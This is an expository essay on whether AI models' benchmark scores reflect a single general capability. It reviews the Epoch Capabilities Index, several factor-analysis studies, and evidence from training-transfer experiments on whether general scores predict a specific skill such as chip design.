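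With four or more tests, one set of loadings usually can't reproduce every correlation exactly. Large errors suggest that one factor is not enough, and this check is a good reason to use factor analysis. Neither method can show why the scores correlate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both methods work best when every model has taken every test, but hardly anyone runs an old model on a new research-level mathematics test, or a new model on a test that every recent model passes. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

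The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. These determine the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This logistic curve is S-shaped. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that level score near 0% and models far above it score near 100%, so the benchmark separates only those in between. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability.

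Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so α(C − D) is 0.97 on ARC-AGI and 0.37 on WeirdML. The expected scores are 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

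The curve can also be used to estimate a model's ECI from its score. A score of 59% on WeirdML and a score of 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to an ECI of about 150, so Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If luck raised a score by five percentage points, the estimate would rise by 2.6 on WeirdML but only 1.3 on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI's curve is steeper. To limit such errors, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

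The difficulties and slopes are also unknown in advance, so Epoch's software estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores at once. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. Epoch sets the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI of 150 is unrelated to an IQ of 150.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, so it can't be evidence that one number is enough. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is "of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity. The index still predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions account for 71% of the differences between models on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse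 on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch calls a similar pattern "Claudiness".

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A company that chose a model for a chip project by ECI alone could therefore overlook one with extra training on circuits. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and an overall index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall index of 160.

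Epoch AI also publishes the correlations between benchmarks. It uses rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, because the relationship between two benchmarks is rarely a straight line. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as its rank on another coding test.

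These correlations depend heavily on when the models were released. METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so another benchmark could more easily rank its models differently. Some of the correlations may also rest on very few models, since Epoch requires two benchmarks to have only five models in common.

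### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, but the researchers concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

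Language modelling here means only predicting the next piece of a text. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be worse at this and better at reasoning, which helps explain why the two were separate factors.

The sample of 29 models was very small for 27 tasks, and 21 of the models were versions of products from just three companies, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the three factors fitted the correlations poorly, below the usual threshold in social science. The factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a more general factor could lie behind them.

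Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many were slight variants of one another, so the researchers removed near-copies in several steps, partly by comparing the models' names, and ended up with 591. Two larger samples that kept more of the variants gave very similar results.

A single factor did not fit the scores of the 591 models well. The researchers settled on a general factor that affects all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%, and scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

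Part of that difference comes from the tests. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test counted three times. The AI tests also left out spatial ability, which a full set of human intelligence tests would include. Many of them had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, with 53 or fewer questions each, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

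Scores on similar subjects were not always strongly correlated. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, whereas scores on ethics and health correlated at 0.98.

### Four analyses from 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for a single factor. Across the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, one factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

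Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports an even larger share, with the first component accounting for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Some of this could reflect scores rising over time, since release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's difference from the line. After this date adjustment, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, which means that models that scored well for their date on one benchmark mostly did so on the others.

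The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. He divided the models into periods and analysed four of the benchmarks within each. The first component's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But with four models and four tests, unrelated scores would give a first component of roughly 60% by chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he instead added models cumulatively, one at a time in order of release, the share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%.

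Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks' scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he takes as a sign that the general factor masks specialisation. But the subtraction itself explains most of this result. If the five tests have equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. Hard mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and simple arithmetic and short coding problems at 0.53, so there may be a real division between difficult reasoning and routine work.

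*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample, more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It analysed answers to individual questions and compared six structures, ranging from six unconnected abilities to a single general one. The paper favoured a structure in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to the benchmark. Given one correct and one incorrect answer left out of the fitting, this structure rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. The structure with six unconnected abilities predicted answers equally well but fitted the correlations worst.

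The evidence for the general factor is firmer than the evidence for the six specific ones. When the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark labels can't fully explain the extra factors. The general factor rose consistently with model size. When the researchers ranked models by this factor, after adjusting for noise such as differences between contributors, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of the top 10% stayed in the top 10%.

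The exception among the recent studies is *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 54 models 13 tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as repeating digits backwards or working out what a character in a story believes. They found two dimensions, the first of which accounted for only 39% of the variation. By the formula above, 13 tests would produce that share if they correlated with each other at about 0.34. The first dimension had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The second was weak and changed when the researchers changed which model families they included. Adding it to the first did not reliably improve predictions for a family they had left out.

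| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% (77% after date adjustment) |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | One general, six specific | Not reported |
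| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | Two | 39% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Krakauer and Hou et al. report principal components, which typically account for more of the variation than factors do. Burnell et al. used rotation, which spreads the shared variation across several factors to make each one easier to interpret, so their 33% understates how much the tasks had in common.

### Why the number of factors differs

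The choice of tests probably matters most. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor only because they included tests of next-word prediction, which the other studies left out. Most of the benchmarks in the other studies use only text, which makes the general factor look broader than it is. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a set of visual puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on the standard benchmarks, although they tested just ten models. None of the six studies tested chip design, so none can show how strongly performance on it depends on the general factor.

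A wider spread of ability among the models tested also strengthens the correlations between benchmark scores, as it does for test scores among employees. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, and between those releases scores on hard mathematics rose by about 34 percentage points a year. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size, the share of variance explained by their first component fell from 39% to 27%.

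Researchers can find different numbers of factors in the same table of scores because they use different rules for deciding which factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, the amount a single test contributes. Parallel analysis shuffles the scores within each column, which destroys any real relationship between the columns, and keeps only components larger than those in the shuffled data. Other rules weigh how well the factors reproduce the correlations against how many factors there are. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model failed their test of fit.

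A more practical test is whether using several abilities instead of one improves predictions of a model's scores on tasks it has not taken. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) reports this test for 65 models and 163 tasks. Given a model's answers to 16 questions, a method with several abilities predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and did better than a method with only one ability. The extra abilities therefore add some predictive information, although the better method also included a general ability that affects every question.

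Missing scores can also distort the result. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks had scores in only 42% of its cells, so his main analysis covers 19 models and five benchmarks. These models and benchmarks were popular at the same time and may not be typical. Krumdick and colleagues and Hou and colleagues avoided the problem by running every model on every task themselves.

Near-copies of models make a sample look larger than it is. If a researcher lists each of 30 different models ten times, the correlations don't change, but the sample appears to contain 300 models. Chance patterns then look less likely than they are, and parallel analysis will accept smaller factors as real. If one family has more copies than the others, its particular strengths and weaknesses will also shape the correlations. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and adjust for it in the later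 stages of their analysis. Hou and colleagues resample whole families instead of single models, which is how they discovered that their second dimension was unstable.

The dispute is partly about emphasis, because the same data can contain a large general factor and several small specific ones. Most of these studies found both kinds when they tested for them.

### Humans and models on one scale

People could take the same benchmarks as AI models and get an ECI of their own, but the index relies on test-takers ranking in the same order on every benchmark, apart from luck. It gives each test-taker a single capability, and the logistic curve that predicts their scores always rises with capability.

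People and models don't fit that pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 and nine people abstract pattern puzzles written in symbols, each with eight possible answers. GPT-5 got 54% right, and the people averaged 43%. They also tested a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. When the boxes appeared only as images, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1, whereas eleven people scored about 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, as the model could. Giving GPT-5 one overall capability score and people another can't explain both results.

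An obvious remedy is to estimate several capabilities for each test-taker. In 2026 researchers extended Epoch's index to four capabilities and added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. In this version, the best models beat every human group in scientific knowledge, but experts still led on abstract puzzles. The positions of the human groups are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs produced conflicting results until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

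The same test may measure different things in people and in models. Hou and colleagues compared correlations between tasks in both. Two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. For digit recall and the Stroop task, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, the correlation was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. Models that recall digits well therefore tend to do better on the Stroop task too, which is hardly true of people.

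## What the general factor predicts about a single skill

A company that knows only a model's general score may want to infer how well the model designs circuits. The reliability of that inference depends partly on why benchmark scores correlate, which factor analysis cannot show.

### The deep and contingent explanations

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, and the model then gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that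 work.

AI systems have acquired specialised skills through both narrow and general training. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of fairly ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

For circuit design, the deep explanation leads to much the same forecast as Yudkowsky's view, and the contingent explanation to much the same forecast as Hanson's. In a contingent world, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Progress could still be fast, because the largest developers can afford to work on many fields at once.

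Burnham took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled in the missing scores from similar cases and ran a principal component analysis. The first component captured about half of the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark he lists. The second was only borderline significant when he compared it with components from random data. It had large positive weights on tests of acting as an agent, such as office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Burnham showed it to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

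Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham reads this as a hint, though not very strong evidence, that progress in one field does not automatically spread to others, which favours the contingent explanation. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, although they might spend that money even if the training generalised very well.

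Anthropic's models have since become much better at mathematics, as their FrontierMath scores show. This fits both explanations, since general ability may have caught up or Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

### A general factor without a general ability

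Psychologists have had a version of this argument for more than a century. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that any set of positively correlated tests will produce a general factor, whatever caused the correlations. He filled tables with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average, even though no ability of any kind had produced the correlations.

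His second simulation follows an idea that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in the 1910s. Shalizi gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 abilities, all independent of one another. Each of 11 tests added up hundreds of these abilities. Some came from a pool of 500 that the other tests also used, and the rest were unique to that test. A single factor described 48% of the variance in the scores, and the data passed a standard check of whether one factor is enough. (He was a little lucky the first time, since the average over a thousand repeats was 29%.)

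The factor appears because the tests overlap. Suppose that one test uses m₁ of the 500 shared abilities and T₁ abilities altogether, and another uses m₂ and T₂. If each test picks its shared abilities at random, the two will have about m₁m₂/500 in common, so

correlation ≈ (m₁m₂/500) / √(T₁T₂)

Shalizi's first test used 478 of the 500 shared abilities and 506 abilities in total, and his tenth used 462 and 612. The two tests should have about 442 abilities in common and correlate at about 442/√(506 × 612), or 0.79. The expected correlation between any two tests is the product of one number for each test, m/√(500T), where m is how many shared abilities the test uses and T is how many abilities it uses in total. A single general factor with those numbers as its loadings implies exactly the same pattern of correlations.

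AI benchmarks probably overlap in this way too. Fixing a bug and proving a theorem both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long text and detect its own mistakes. A general factor would appear even if those abilities were entirely separate.

Defenders of g reply that their case rests on more than a single table of correlations. Krakauer's summary of their evidence reports that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and that g predicts education, health and job performance in people. This is a good answer to the objection that g is an accident of the choice of tests. It is less effective against Thomson's model, because two broad sets of tests that use the same pool of abilities would also rank people similarly.

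Shalizi concedes that a single general ability could exist, even though factor analysis gives no evidence about whether it does. He compares the method to a stopped watch, which may happen to be right. He also concedes that Thomson's model produces too neat a result, since real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that the model's imaginary tests pass.

The cause of the general factor may not matter much for prediction. A sum of many separate abilities can predict performance on a new task if the task uses the same abilities. Shalizi's fifth test used 229 shared abilities and 473 of its own. Its loading was 0.42, so the general factor accounted for 17% of the variance in its scores. Chip design could resemble that test if it depends heavily on knowledge of signal timing, physical layout and design software that other benchmarks don't require.

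### Skills that share only a trend

As with children's shoe sizes and reading scores, a shared trend is enough to make two skills correlate. Suppose that a model's score on each skill is the sum of a trend, which depends only on its release date, and an independent part:

circuit score = trend + a

law score = trend + b

If the trend has a variance of 4 across the models, and a and b are unrelated and have a variance of 1 each, then each score has a variance of 5. The two scores share only the trend, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Adjusting for date removes the trend and leaves a and b, which have a correlation of zero.

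The correlation also depends on how long a period the models cover. If a researcher keeps only models from a period half as long, a steady trend produces half the spread, so its variance drops from 4 to 1 and the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

If the correlation between real scores disappeared after adjusting for release date, that would not prove the contingent explanation, because the adjustment would also remove the effect of a single ability that rose steadily with release date. If the correlation remained, it must have a source other than a shared trend. That source could be a single ability or a developer that outspends its rivals in every field.

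Ryan Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 short reasoning tasks, which had an average rank correlation of 0.64. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When he correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks, the average fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Differences in model size had therefore inflated the original correlations, but most of the relationship remained.

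Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is illusory because it mostly stands in for size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave a first factor with 72% of the variance the tasks shared. His own method allows for size and for the S-shaped relationship, and its two largest factors had 41% and 36%, but they had 41% and 37% when he left out the allowance for size. Allowing for the S-shaped relationship split the general factor, and also allowing for size made almost no difference. His results support a smaller correlation between tasks better than they support the claim that the general factor is just size.

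### Predicting scores on paid work

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu used release date in place of model size because developers mostly keep the sizes of the leading models secret.

The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. Four benchmarks are economic. In GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

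Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those. Across these configurations, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
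| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the shared variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The main factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of the factors | 0.505 | Supported |
| Date adjustment shrinks the main factor | Drop of at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | Not supported |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | A separate factor that passes parallel analysis | One factor in total | Not supported |
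| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Smaller squared error, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Smaller by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

Release date explained about half of the variance between models on the main factor (R² = 0.505). After adjustment for date, the factor still accounted for 59.6% of the shared variance, which suggests that it is more than a trend over time.

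The third hypothesis failed by a tenth of a percentage point, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so these data could hardly have settled it. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points. The fourth hypothesis failed more clearly. The economic benchmarks grouped together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported three.

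The fifth hypothesis bears most directly on predicting a single skill. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, testing each prediction on models not used in the fitting. On the four economic benchmarks, release date and model scale accounted for 45.9% of the differences between models. A single index, the average of the other 11 scores, accounted for 77.1%, and using three factors raised this only to 80.8%. The extra factors helped slightly more on the other eight benchmarks, so the gain was not specific to paid work.

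The small advantage of several factors depended on the statistical method. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, two linear methods that predict a score as a weighted sum. It reversed on all four economic benchmarks with random forests and gradient boosting, which group models through a series of yes-or-no splits. The 96 rows were little data for these tree methods, which were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single index. The linear result therefore deserves more trust, but Zhu had not specified in the plan which method's result would count.

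Zhu also never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been the most useful comparison for chip design. A prediction for GDPval could draw on Terminal-Bench, both customer-service tests, and a harder version of Terminal-Bench that Zhu had classed as scientific coding. The 77.1% therefore doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict professional work. Someone predicting chip-design skill from a general leaderboard would have no similar hardware test to use, so the prediction would probably be worse.

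### Choosing among the leading models

A company with a chip project will normally choose from a few leading models with similar general scores. This narrow range of scores weakens their correlation with any single skill, an effect called range restriction that also occurs among people an employer has already hired.

As an illustration, suppose that the standard deviation of the leading models' general scores is 0.3 times that of the full set. Putting Zhu's 0.79 into the range-restriction formula gives

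0.3 × 0.79 / √(1 − 0.79² + 0.3² × 0.79²) ≈ 0.36

The 0.3 is an assumption. The 0.79 is an average of rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, but the formula is meant for an ordinary correlation, which here would be between a general score and one skill. The result shows roughly how large the effect could be, but it doesn't estimate the effect for any real group of models.

If general scores and skill scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the model with the higher general score has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of also being better at the skill. That chance is 79% for two models drawn from the full set, but only 62% for two of the leading models.

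Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) encountered this problem with real scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They built BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. When they used its predictions to complete a leaderboard, 83.8% of model pairs were in the right order, rising to 92.1% for pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

The order of the leading models can also change with the choice of tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that adding difficult coding benchmarks to an index gives coding more weight, so a model that is good at coding rises in the index without having changed. He suspects that this explains part of the apparent speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-2024, though he describes the evidence as far from conclusive. Models trained to reason arrived at about that time, but so did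 many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. An index made up mostly of coding and mathematics is probably a better guide to writing RTL than to deciding how to trade power against area.

### Predicting a new model and predicting a new task

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws, an early systematic way to predict one score from several others. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size, training data and training compute. Ruan and his co-authors instead reduced a set of standard benchmark scores to a few principal components, which they treated as the model's capabilities. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score on another task from those components. Outsiders can use this method on models whose size is secret.

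Kearns tested the idea on his 19 reasoning tasks and found that models' scores on other tasks were a much better guide than their size. He held out each task in turn, fitted the predictions to the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the highest 20%, which resembles forecasting a stronger generation of models from a weaker one. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from size alone and 1.47 for predictions from principal components of the other tasks' scores. Kearns's own factors reduced the error to 1.16, but the further improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

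BenchPress does the same with much sparser data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. Predictions were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more. The first factor was general capability. The second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite other research linking the second factor to how much a model has trained on that kind of task, which would fit the contingent explanation. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

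They also predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they had one score from the new model, 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 points with ten. The last figure understates the error because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, a median error of 2.6 points means that about three-quarters of the 20 real predictions missed by more than that.

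Agents' scores are also fairly predictable. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 performance measures for combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. One benchmark's scores could predict another's to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In all these cases, other models had already been tested on the benchmark. Results are harder to predict on a benchmark that the prediction method was not fitted to. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) compares the two problems for coding agents. For new combinations of model and harness, the predictions came close to those of an oracle, an idealised predictor that sets an upper limit. When the researchers fitted their method to three benchmarks and applied it to a fourth, it beat a simple baseline but was still far from the oracle.

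Results from several older models on a chip-design test can therefore support a reasonable forecast of the next model's score. Without any such results, the general score is a much weaker guide, and neither BenchPress nor observational scaling laws can make up for the missing data.

### Matching a model to what a task demands

Another approach, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A rating of 0 means the question makes almost no demand on that ability, and the top rating, 5+, is for demands beyond the highest level the rating guide describes. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

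Researchers give a model these questions and record how its success rate falls as each demand rises, which produces a profile of the model's abilities. To predict whether the model will solve a new question, they rate the question's demands and compare them with the profile. This works even if no other model has tried the question.

The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models, ranging from small Llama models to OpenAI's o1. The team measured accuracy as the chance that the method would give a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Depending on the model, the method scored 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from tasks used in the fitting, and 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks left out of the fitting.

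The ratings also show that a benchmark may not test what its designers say it tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were testing with those the questions measured. For nine benchmarks, including ones based on the SAT and the LSAT, the two lists had nothing in common.

Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, because the ability creates no differences between their scores. ADeLe is meant to avoid this problem. If every model in a sample failed at chip layout, for example, the analysis would find no layout factor, and someone relying on the general factor could not tell from it that layout had been left out.

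ADeLe's results come from models that are now old, and the left-out tasks were text questions from existing benchmarks, which are very different from designing a complete circuit. The profiles also describe models on their own. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that the software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. For example, well-specified tools reduce the need to work out which actions are possible. A circuit simulator could similarly expose mistakes that the model would otherwise miss, so a profile of the model alone might underrate it as a chip designer.

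### Unfamiliar tasks

To tell the deep and contingent worlds apart, Burnham suggested finding a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. But he cautioned that outsiders can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. He added that benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract attention, which makes surprising failures look more common than they are.

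By August 2026, models' scores had improved on puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, even though developers are unlikely to have trained their models on that game. In MirrorCode, another Epoch AI test, models write large software packages from scratch, and they do almost as well in programming languages with little public code as in popular ones. Both results count against the strictest version of the contingent explanation, in which a model improves only at what its developer has paid for.

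The MirrorCode result is encouraging for RTL, which is also scarce in public text. But a model working on software in an obscure language can reuse most of what it knows from Python, and less of that knowledge may carry over to RTL, which describes hardware.

A third test, EBR-bench, was less encouraging. In it, models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. They are not bad at it to begin with, but they have shown little or no improvement from one game to the next. By contrast, a human engineer new to a design tool would expect to improve with every project.

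Epoch AI is less certain how well models generalise to tasks further from their training, especially when the results are hard to check. Chip design includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. A simulator can find many faults in RTL code within minutes, but engineers may not know whether they chose the right overall design until the finished chip comes back from the factory.

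## What training experiments show about transfer

Correlations can't show whether training in mathematics improves circuit design. To test this, researchers can train one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics, then compare both on circuit design. Because the copies have the same size, release date and earlier training, any difference between them must come from the mathematics training or from chance. Repeating the training with a different random seed shows how much the results vary by chance.

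Few universities can afford to run training experiments on large models. Most of the experiments below use models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, whereas the largest open models have a trillion or more.

The extra training usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it gets only the problems. It writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem:

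advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time. A model that almost never produces a working circuit will therefore learn very slowly from pass-or-fail scores.

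### Gains that are not skill

A model trained in one field can score better in another without becoming more skilled in it. The most common reason is that it has learned the expected answer format. A marking program typically looks for the final answer in a set place, and a base model, which has only learned to continue text, often puts it somewhere else. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, then tested it on 500 ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model had scored 13% largely because it ignored the answer template, which fine-tuning taught it. The researchers credit the transfer to reinforcement learning, which added only the last ten percentage points.

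Scores below the level of guessing are a warning sign that the marking may have failed. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so guessing should get about 10%. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model trained on mathematics scored 1.1%. This is probably because the marking program couldn't find the model's answers, not because the model had forgotten nearly everything it knew.

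Even a model's starting score depends on how researchers run the test. Before any additional training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.4% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems in one of the studies below and 77.8% in another.

Researchers can search their own training set for copies of the test questions, but they can rarely search the base model's original training data. If that data contained plenty of mathematics, almost any further training may bring out an ability the model already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which random or even wrong rewards improved mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models. Most of the experiments below use Qwen models.

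An agent's persistence can be mistaken for skill, because a model that learns to keep working until it has a complete answer will pass more tests even if each step is no better than before.

### From mathematics to code and science

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with fine-tuning.

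Outside mathematics, the copies diverged. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9% with fine-tuning. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% with reinforcement learning and to 55.9% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also damaged everyday abilities such as following instructions, where the test score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Huan and colleagues found a similar divide among more than 20 models trained by other developers.

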